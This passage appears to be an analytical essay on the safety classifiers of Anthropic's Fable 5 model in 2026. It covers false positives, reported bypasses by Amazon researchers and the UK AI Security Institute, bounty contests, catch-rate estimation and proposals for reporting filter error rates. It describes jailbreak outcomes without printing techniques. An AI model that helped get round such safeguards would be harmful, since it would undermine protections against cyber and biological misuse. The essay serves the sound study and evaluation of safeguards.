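Loukides's remark that criminals will find a way regardless is closer to the fourth judgment, that the safeguards are ineffective. A stronger version of that point is that criminals can use a model without filters. Unlike a blocked greeting, that would be a reason to doubt that a safeguard prevents harm.

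Unfiltered models do exist. Claburn interviewed the founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that helps people remove the guardrails from AI models. Whether these models make Fable 5's filters pointless depends on how much more Fable 5 could help with dangerous tasks than they can. Anthropic says its assessments show that, in biology, Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else. If so, the biology filter can prevent harm until an unfiltered model catches up. The argument that filters are pointless is much stronger for tasks that weaker models already do well, and it becomes important in the dispute over the export controls.

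These reactions, like the complaints to the BBC about Meta's bans, come mostly from people with a grievance, so we can't tell from them how common each judgment was. Security researchers and biologists also ran into the filters far more than most users. Claburn notes that with an estimated 18 to 30 million users, even a small share of thwarted users "makes a racket." Some people barely mentioned the restrictions. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, for example, wrote that Fable 5 was considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used.

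### The government acts on a miss

On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order cited national security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called the treasury secretary about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, said the White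 House had first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined.

Other evidence about misses had been public since June 9. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced that it had obtained harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days of work, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a harmful task. Other testers had less success. Anthropic reported at the launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would work for a wide range of harmful requests, and had not found one. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and none worked.

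These results are much better evidence of the filters' effectiveness than a blocked "hello." Together they suggest that the filters stopped casual attackers but that a skilled team could make progress against them in days. The outcome depended heavily on who was attacking and what they were trying to do, which is a reason not to read too much into either the bounty or the Amazon report alone.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass was. Anthropic found in its tests that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the behavior as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as part of its safety margin. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026)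 relays similar criticism from security researcher Kate Moussouris.

There was no agreed scale for settling the disagreement. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion. The UK institute's result seems harder to dismiss because its testers described the answers they got as malicious, but Anthropic later wrote that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor.

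The controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Officials had acted because of a miss, and they accepted more false positives as part of the remedy. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the "hello" and "cancer" stories influenced them.

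If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the new classifier's extra interruptions to programmers may not have prevented much harm. Requests that it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and the government may have feared that attackers could extend the bypass to more dangerous tasks. Without seeing the Amazon report or the government's reasoning, outsiders can't tell which side had the better case.

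Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The wording is Anthropic's, and the company had an interest in repeating the praise. If this account is accurate, the department restricted a model whose original safeguards its own experts thought very good. Strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials find intolerable, and the restriction would suggest that a single miss mattered more to the decision than the filters' overall strength.

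Politicians in Europe objected instead to losing the model, as many blocked users had on a smaller scale. They did not argue that its filters were useless. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, said dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson accepted that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but said measures against them should not discriminate against partners.

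### What journalists concluded

Press coverage was split in the same way. Reports about blocked questions dealt mainly with accuracy, while doubts about whether the safeguards worked appeared in reports about the bypass. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the model had returned with stronger protection and more false positives.

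| Report | Main subject | Judgment of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | the launch | none |
| Claburn | blocked greetings and cancer questions | annoying and inaccurate |
| TechCrunch | security researchers' complaints | inaccurate |
| Business Insider | a test with simple questions | inaccurate |
| Goldman | the hidden limit | unfair, according to the critics it quotes |
| Understanding AI | the hidden limit and strict filters | inaccurate, but understandably strict |
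| SiliconANGLE | the export controls | none of its own; it reports officials' fear of a miss |
| Infosecurity Magazine | the model's return | none; it reports Anthropic's and the testers' views |

Claburn's opening, typical of the early coverage, describes a model "trying so hard to be safe that it's hurting its own userbase." *Understanding AI* called Fable 5 the most locked-down public model so far and said Anthropic was understandably cautious about a model with such hacking abilities. These writers read the false positives as too much caution, as did the chemistry teacher who was unsure only about the threshold. Anthropic may have encouraged that interpretation by announcing in advance that the filters would be too strict.

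Journalists may have been less likely to call the filters ineffective because they could not easily test for misses. A reporter can check for a false positive by typing "What is protein?" and publish the result within the hour, but would need unusual skills and probably legal advice to find out whether the model will help with a cyberattack. News coverage of misses therefore depended on what testers, companies and officials chose to reveal.

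Belief in the safeguards also depended on how carefully reporters repeated claims about them. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that US government researchers had tested the new safeguards and described them as "extraordinarily strong." Anthropic had said, in its own words, that the researchers thought this of the old safeguards too. Readers could easily have concluded that the new classifier had turned a weak system into a strong one, although the testers reportedly thought highly of both.

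### After the return

False positives then rose for some Fable 5 users and fell for others. From July 1, programmers could expect more interruptions because of the new classifier. Anthropic said that after the August 7 update, people should see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

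If the 85% cut in biology fallbacks applied evenly to Adiniaev and colleagues' health questions, the share that fell back would drop from 48.6% to about 7%. The true figure could be lower, because the update targeted everyday questions like these. Anthropic defended releasing the model with the original filter by saying that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users who never asked about biology got the model sooner as a result, but the drawbacks fell mostly on biologists.

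A survey of programmers and people with health questions in June, July and September would have shown whether their beliefs about how many attacks the filters stopped changed along with the false positives. There seems to be no such survey, and no poll that asked users the same question before and after the launch. The complaints and articles from June can't replace one, because the "hello" reports, the hidden limit and the export controls all came within four days. Anthropic had also just filed to go public, and was suing the government over an earlier Pentagon decision to blacklist it. Any of these could have led someone to trust the company less on June 13 than on June 8.

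## Designing safeguards so that mistakes cost less trust

Fable 5 lacks before-and-after surveys, as do nearly all the designs that AI companies use to make false positives rarer or less harmful. Companies measure how often their filters block people and how well the filters resist attack, and academics measure how satisfied people are with a refusal, but hardly anyone seems to have asked whether people think the safeguards work.

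| Design choice | Tested on error rates | Tested on satisfaction | Tested on perceived efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a classifier | yes | no | no |
| Checking requests in two stages | yes | no | no |
| Fallback to a weaker model | only how often it happens | no | no |
| Partial answers | no | yes | no |
| Safe completions | yes | ratings of helpfulness | partly, for single answers |
| Verified access | no | no | no |
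| Giving reasons for a refusal | no | yes | no |
| Appeals | no | no | no |

### Retraining a classifier

More accurate classifiers can reduce false positives without letting more threats through. Accuracy is difficult to achieve in biology, where harmless and harmful projects can involve the same steps. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of a snake's venom.

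Anthropic's biology classifier learns from examples based on a written list of rules. Before the August 2026 update, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. Rules about what to permit are as important as rules about what to block, and were earlier described by Sharma and colleagues as essential for limiting over-refusal.

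The word "generally" allows for some loss of protection. Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows the classifier's boundary moving into the safety margin, so a disguised request now has less margin to cross. The retrained classifier may be accurate enough to make up for this, but Anthropic did not publish the catch rates needed to check.

The cybersecurity figures are also ambiguous. In one passage about Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives, and in another, about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two figures describe the same change only if nearly all the interventions were mistakes.

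### Checking in two stages

Two-stage checking can reduce false positives because the system blocks a request only if a lightweight first classifier flags it and a slower, more accurate one then flags it too.

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and 98% of harmful ones. The second stage clears 98% of the harmless requests it receives and blocks 97% of the harmful ones. If their errors are independent:

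Harmless requests blocked = 5% × 2% = 0.1%

Harmful requests caught = 98% × 97% ≈ 95%

The second classifier alone would block 2% of harmless requests and catch 97% of harmful ones. Adding the first stage cuts false positives to a twentieth and lowers the catch rate by about two percentage points. It also saves a lot of computing, because the more compute-intensive second classifier runs on only about one request in twenty.

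The two classifiers' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both may flag a harmless question about snake venom for the same reason, especially if engineers trained them on the same examples. If the second stage cleared only 80% of the harmless requests the first had flagged, the system would block 1% of all harmless requests, ten times as many as before. If both classifiers tended to miss the same harmful requests, the catch rate would rise slightly, to 97% at most. Shared errors therefore mainly hurt people making harmless requests. Determined attackers are a separate problem, because they only have to fool one of the two stages.

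Cunningham and colleagues reduced the overlap between their classifiers by pairing a probe of the model's internal activity with a separate language model that reads the text. In tests on a collection of attacks, the two agreed less than two language models did, and combining their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. On live traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

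Anthropic's published refusal rates make its progress since 2025 look greater than it was. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues compared this with their own refusal rate of 0.05%. But the earlier classifiers protected an older model and covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic.

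| System | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| First two-stage version | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final two-stage version | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

Refusals fell by about a third from the older design to the final one, and the rate of serious weaknesses fell by almost three-quarters. A fall in both is much better evidence of progress than a fall in refusals alone, though the number of weaknesses is small. The testers made only about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, they would have found about four weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

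Scientists may benefit less than other users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the kind of probe they use as a first stage flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, though the second stage presumably clears most of them.

### Softer responses

Companies can also make each mistake less disruptive for the user. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised developers to have their software send blocked requests to an older model, Sonnet 4. With Fable 5, Anthropic made this kind of fallback automatic in its own apps. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app labels the answer with the model that wrote it and keeps using the weaker model until the user switches back. Users who turn the feature off can edit a blocked message or send it to another model themselves.

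Falling back to a weaker model gives up little protection if that model can't help much with the dangerous task. The right model may therefore depend on the subject. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 but requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8, perhaps because it considers Opus 5 too capable at hacking.

Anthropic faced criticism despite using a fallback. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers after they learned that Fable 5 would reroute some questions. The hidden limit became public at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the backlash was about rerouting. A fair test would randomly assign users to a fallback or a flat refusal.

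*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider whether its answer to a sensitive question would be dangerous. Earlier models mostly judged what the user seemed to intend, which made refusals depend too much on wording. For example, the earlier model o3 fully answered one technical question about fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information.

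During training, graders score each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the model learns to earn the highest reward:

Reward = h × s

A model gets no credit for a clearly dangerous answer, even a useful one, and little for a safe but bare refusal. It gets more for giving general information without the dangerous details, or for explaining why it can't help and suggesting a safer alternative.

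OpenAI asked outside reviewers to compare answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, some of them harmless. Three to five people judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
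| GPT-5 Thinking, trained on safe completions | 90% | 56% |

Comparing the two test models is fairer than comparing GPT-5 with o3, because the test models differed only in their safety training, while GPT-5 was also more capable than o3. Safe completions made the test model much more helpful and left it about as safe. In OpenAI's automated tests, it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. Several partial answers may also help an attacker more together than any one of them would alone.

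The automated tests probably overstate the gain in helpfulness. Helpfulness scores for malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition. A refusal with some safety advice scores higher even if the user learns nothing they wanted to know.

OpenAI's reviewers came closer to judging effectiveness than participants in most chatbot studies did. They rated how likely each answer was to enable harm, using their own judgment instead of the company's rules. But they could see the dangerous answers, which most users never see, and they judged one answer at a time. Their ratings don't show whether someone who gets a safe completion thinks the safeguard would stop a poisoner.

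Safe completions can also be more honest than the partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested. People liked those answers more than refusals, but the answers concealed what they left out. In OpenAI's example, GPT-5's answer explicitly identifies the details it omits. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method, adding an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This should weaken protection only slightly, though users with a harmless purpose still won't get the answer they asked for.

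### Verified access

A classifier can't tell from the text alone whether a question about a virus comes from a virologist. Some companies therefore apply a more permissive filter to professionals who prove who they are. Verification lowers the base rate of harmful requests in the formula for the best threshold. If vetted users are a tenth as likely as others to send a harmful request, the filter should require about ten times as much evidence before blocking one of theirs.

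Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. In October it divided its program for security professionals into three tiers, which are described in *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | individuals and organizations that defend systems | photo ID and possibly a live selfie; business details for organizations; secure accounts | two days |
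| Red Team Access | organizations that test defenses by simulating attacks | background checks, controlled devices, evidence of experience | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | the same checks and a review with the US government | none |

Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into blocks on work that their tier allows. The program also excludes people on the free plan, which won't reassure the security researcher on Reddit who suspected that Fable 5's filters were meant to sell access.

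Biologists have had fewer options. As of August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences program, but most biology and chemistry researchers still had to use its weaker Opus models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI says its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. A scientist at a small laboratory may have a good reason to ask a question but no way to qualify, so verified access can reduce complaints about accuracy while creating new ones about fairness.

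Members also give up some privacy. Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. After customers gave feedback about data retention, Anthropic developed a system that stores a business's data in cloud infrastructure the business controls. By default, the customer also does any human review. This protects confidential work, and Anthropic says it can still detect misuse, but a company may be reluctant to investigate its own employees.

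There is little public information about how many people use these programs. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, describes the growth of Project Glasswing, which gives organizations that secure important software access to a Mythos model. The project began in April with about 50 partners, and partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by the time Anthropic announced the expansion. Giving defenders access clearly helped, but Anthropic sets the criteria for joining, so the number of partners doesn't show what share of blocked professionals now have the access they need.

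### Notices, explanations and appeals

A visible notice lets people recognize and report a mistake, which Fable 5's hidden limit did not. But a notice that leaves out the cause can make an ordinary block look absurd. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, which might explain some of the blocked greetings. If the notice had identified a stored memory as the cause, users would have had less reason to think the filter was reacting to the word "hello." The same detail could help attackers work out what to change, so companies may reasonably keep notices vague for the most dangerous subjects.

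Evidence on whether explanations restore trust is thin. The studies of chatbot refusals, sonar aids and the nuclear plant all found some benefit from openness, but none observed a loss of trust and then tested whether an explanation reversed it.

Fable 5 users can report a mistaken block through a feedback button. Anthropic uses the reports to improve its classifiers, which may help later users more than the one who complained. In an earlier description of its cybersecurity program, Anthropic included a section on appeals and said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Under the current version, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

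Users can move a legitimate message out of the junk folder, but if they could overrule a weapons filter, attackers could too, so someone at the company has to correct its mistakes. Anthropic could test whether correcting them quickly restores trust by reviewing a random half of complaints within an hour and the rest at its usual pace, then asking the users in both groups how many attacks they think the filter stops.

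Mistaken blocks can also cost users money. To deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says it charges for such blocks only in the categories where false positives are rarest. Still, a customer who pays for a wrongly blocked question has good reason to call the system unfair. Refunding confirmed mistakes would address that complaint while keeping most of the cost to attackers.

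### When false positives are worth their cost

For catastrophic harms, making a filter less annoying may be the wrong priority. Suppose a company narrows its filter so that it blocks 15,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000 but misses one more dangerous request. If each mistaken block wastes five minutes, the change saves about 7,000 hours, or about 2% of 40 years. Counting only time, the change would lose more than it saved if the extra miss had more than a 2% chance of killing one person with 40 years left to live. For an attack that would kill a thousand such people, the threshold would be 1 in 50,000.

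The calculation leaves out lost research and worse medical answers, which could matter far more than five minutes. It also depends on how likely a missed request is to lead to an attack, which nobody knows well.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The cases don't prove that any of the scientists meant harm, but they suggest that a job in science is not enough to show that a request is safe. This is a problem for verified access as well as for narrower filters.

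When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it said that making cybersecurity safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge" that no AI developer it knew of had yet met. It has since narrowed some of its filters anyway. Fable 5.1 lets users search for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can fix and attackers can exploit. Tests by Anthropic and by outside organizations it commissioned found no critical way past the new safeguards. But tests for ways past the safeguards can't measure the harm from requests that the rules now permit.

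Strict filters can also make people less safe. A defender who can't use the best model may overlook a flaw that a criminal later finds, which makes a high rate of false positives harder to justify in cybersecurity than in biological weapons research. A company that keeps a broad filter can still offer a good fallback and a clear notice, since neither requires changing the threshold.

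## Reporting how well a safeguard works

Outsiders have only the maker's published figures to judge whether a filter's benefits justify its mistakes. The best-known figure for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in "less than 5% of sessions". This figure doesn't measure how many of the triggers were mistakes, which users the mistakes affected, or how many dangerous requests the filters stopped. It would be consistent with a filter that interrupted 4% of sessions at random or with one that stopped every attacker and hardly anyone else.

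### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.25% of harmless requests, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false positive in a session of 20 harmless requests is:

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A user with 30 such sessions a month sends 600 requests, and the chance of at least one false positive in the month is:

1 − 0.9975⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The company could report 0.25%, 5% or 78% for the same filter, and each figure would be correct.

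In practice, mistakes are not independent, because people tend to ask about the same subjects repeatedly. In the extreme case, one user in 20 might get a false positive in nearly every session while everyone else got none. About 5% of sessions would still contain a false positive, but only 5% of users would ever see one. Biologists and security staff are likely to be among those users. If a filter wrongly blocked 10% of a biology teacher's requests, it would interrupt 88% of the teacher's 20-request sessions.

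*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test published under a pseudonym, shows that Fable 5's mistakes fell unevenly. It gave the model 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects, all from a standard academic exam.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
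| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5's overall rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many biology questions the author chose to include. The author stresses that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but with so few questions, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The filter blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but the true rate for those subjects could still be up to about 6%. At that rate, someone who sends 600 requests a month would see dozens of mistakes.

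### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with a fixed set of harmless questions that look dangerous. An early example, XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), has 250 handwritten ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything.

For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Cui and colleagues used language models to write 80,000 harmless prompts of this kind. They found that models that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. This pattern would make a false positive mildly reassuring, although the study compared the models' own refusals rather than separate classifiers. FalseReject, from 2025, covers 44 categories of sensitive requests. Public sets like these get easier over time because developers can train their models on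 them.

Developers also have private test sets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that, with its classifiers on, the model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts through the developer interface and 0.49% in the Claude app. The prompts covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. Yet when Adiniaev and colleagues tested the same model that week, nearly half of their health questions were rerouted to Opus 4.8.

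Both results can be right. Anthropic counted a prompt as refused only if the model declined to engage with it. Automatic switching was on, so a question that Opus 4.8 answered probably counted as a success. The set may also have contained few biology questions.

The corresponding figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, are 0% and 0.34%. But Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The results therefore measure how readily the model itself refuses, and would have been the same even if the classifiers had blocked every request.

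Samples of real traffic better reflect what users experience. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic took cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked how many the new filter would block. The new filter blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's filter but more than Opus 5's.

This method has weaknesses too. A language model that applies the same policy as the classifier may miss the same cases. For a related test on searches for software flaws, Anthropic used traffic that its monitoring probes had detected, so the sample excluded any requests the probes missed.

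The samples also need to be large. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.25% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless requests. That is feasible for Anthropic, which said at the launch that it would keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But random samples are of little use for finding misses. If one allowed request in a million is harmful, a sample of 38,000 will most likely contain none.

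### Estimating the catch rate

Developers therefore estimate catch rates from staged attacks. In one test, Fable 5 tried to write attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. This rate can't be generalized to all cyberattacks, because the attempts covered only 41 flaws in one piece of software and the task was not disguised as harmless. The classifiers also took 27 turns on average to flag an attempt, so the model may have done some of the work by then.

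Tests with an active attacker are more realistic. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns on each task. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic also invited people to attack the safeguards for a reward. The 1,000 hours of testing it cited at launch appear to have been spent mostly in a public contest on a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. That contest drew about 100,000 attempts, and two succeeded, each on a single task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks as fully as a real attacker might.

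Repeated attempts help attackers, just as repeated use makes a false positive more likely for users. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In one set of tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore counts the model as passing only if it withstands every attack in a series, and it plots how the pass rate changes as the series gets longer. Anthropic made a similar estimate in words, writing that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts." An official might find that more useful than a percentage, because it gives an idea of how much time and expertise an attack would take.

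The number of misses also depends on the company's policy, so a company can count fewer misses than its testers do, just as it can count fewer false positives than its users do. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible bypasses. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the model had only answered requests that Anthropic's policy permits. Four of the sessions still ended with a working exploit, although the testers needed help from outside the model for the critical steps.

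A catch rate applies only to the attacks that someone tried. Fable 5 had already done well in most of these tests when the government learned of Amazon's bypass.

### What companies and platforms disclose

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. The share of harmful activity caught can have risen tenfold only if the old safeguards caught a tenth or less of it. More likely, the new safeguards cover many more kinds of request, including harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledges that they can create friction for harmless users.

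Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI forecasts how often the new model would produce forbidden content. It took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. It then tested the method on the old model, whose true rates it already knew, and found that the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. A company could forecast its filter's false positives in the same way and publish the margin of error.

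For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones, so readers can see both kinds of error together. But OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards, so the results don't show how well its filters work. Google reported unjustified refusals in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro only as a change from the previous model, so readers can't tell how often they occurred.

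Some reports merge the two errors. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a downloadable model for classifying content and gives its accuracy as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The larger version scored 82.9% on one test. A filter would get that score if it caught 71% of harmful items and never blocked a harmless one, or if it caught every harmful item but 29% of the items it blocked were harmless.

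Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to publish, at least once a year, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which could reveal that a filter works well in German but badly in Maltese. Critics of the early reports often objected that each platform chose its own format and definitions. Platforms have had to use common templates for data collected since July 2025.

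The article still does not specify which error to count. A platform could report the share of automated removals it later reversed, but that share is only a lower bound on its false positives and leaves out violations it failed to catch. A high accuracy figure can also mean little when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a filter that removes nothing is right 99.9% of the time.

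### A one-page report

A company could fit the most important figures on one page. The example below uses an imaginary filter and invented numbers. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Result for version 2, in one month |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 200 million requests, of which the filter blocked 520,000 (0.26%) |
| False positive rate | 0.25% of harmless requests, or 0.21% if blocks on honest dual-use requests don't count |
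| People affected | 3% of sessions and 24% of users had at least one false positive |
| False positive rate by subject | biology and chemistry 6%, cybersecurity 3%, everything else 0.1% |
| Precision | 2% (1.5–2.7%), from a review of 2,000 randomly chosen blocks |
| Catch rate for openly harmful requests | 970 of 1,000, or 97% (96–98%) |
| Catch rate against skilled attackers | 22 of 25 tasks withstood 40 hours of attack each, or 88% (70–96%) |
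| Severity of the three successful attacks | two minor, one moderate, none critical |
| Outside tests | two laboratories chose the attacks and could publish without the company's approval |
| False positives since version 1 | down from 0.60%; looser rules account for 0.20 points of the fall and a better classifier for 0.15 |
| Catch rates since version 1 | on the same tests, version 1 caught 96% of openly harmful requests and withstood 21 of 25 skilled attacks |

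Any one of these figures could mislead by itself. A precision of 2% is normal when threats are rare, though it looks very poor. The 97% is impressive but is little evidence of how the filter performs against skilled attackers. The rise from 21 to 22 tasks is far too small to show that the filter got better at stopping skilled attackers.

The row on subjects would matter most to people who run into the filter often. Anthropic could probably fill it in already. Its help page names the categories with the lowest false positive rates, so it has almost certainly compared rates across categories. To report severity, companies could use the scale Anthropic has proposed.

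Comparisons with an earlier version are fair only if the company runs both versions on the same tests. Anthropic reported Fable 5's refusal rate in the Claude app as 0.49% in June and 0.59% in September, and attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests. The change is larger than some of the differences between models in the same table.

### Objections to publishing

A detailed report might help attackers find a filter's weakest points, which is also an argument for keeping airport test results classified. A total such as 22 of 25 reveals little, but a list of the three tasks that failed could guide an attacker. A company could publish the totals immediately, share the details with outside testers and governments, and describe each weakness publicly after fixing it. False positive rates by subject are less sensitive, because users soon discover which subjects the filter blocks.

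Reviewers also often can't tell whether a block was correct, because the text of a request rarely reveals the sender's intent. This uncertainty affects precision much more than the false positive rate. If the reviewers of the imaginary filter could not decide about a further 5% of blocks, its precision could be anywhere from 2% to 7%, but its false positive rate would fall only from 0.25% to 0.24% even if all of those requests were harmful. The catch rates would not change, because they come from staged attacks whose purpose the testers know. A company can account for this uncertainty by publishing how many cases its reviewers could not settle.

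Companies may also choose or present their measures in a flattering way. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports researchers' criticism that Anthropic disclosed declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline." One decline was in how the model handles the risk of self-harm. Anthropic mentions it in the card's executive summary, so on this point the complaint is about emphasis rather than concealment. The researchers saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

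A standard list of measures would leave companies less room to choose, especially if outsiders picked the test attacks. But a company could still game the list by replacing its blocks with vague partial answers, which would lower its reported false positives without giving harmless users any more help. Reviewers would therefore have to check some of the answers the filter let through, as well as the requests it blocked.

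### Would the figures change what people believe?

There is very little evidence on whether publishing error rates changes people's belief that a safeguard works. In the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people who knew the aid's false alarm rate trusted it somewhat more, but they weren't told how often it missed mines or asked how many they thought it caught.

People complained about Fable 5 even though Anthropic had reported that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a poor test of whether disclosure helps, because many of the people complaining worked in fields where the filters triggered far more often. The figure also didn't show how many attacks the filters stopped.

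A fuller report could reduce some people's confidence, and sometimes it should. A user who assumed that the imaginary filter stopped everyone would learn that skilled attackers had beaten it on three of 25 tasks. A user who had concluded from a blocked greeting that it stopped nobody would have good reason to trust it more. An experiment on such reports should therefore measure whether people's estimates of the catch rate become more accurate, because a flattering report could also raise overall trust.
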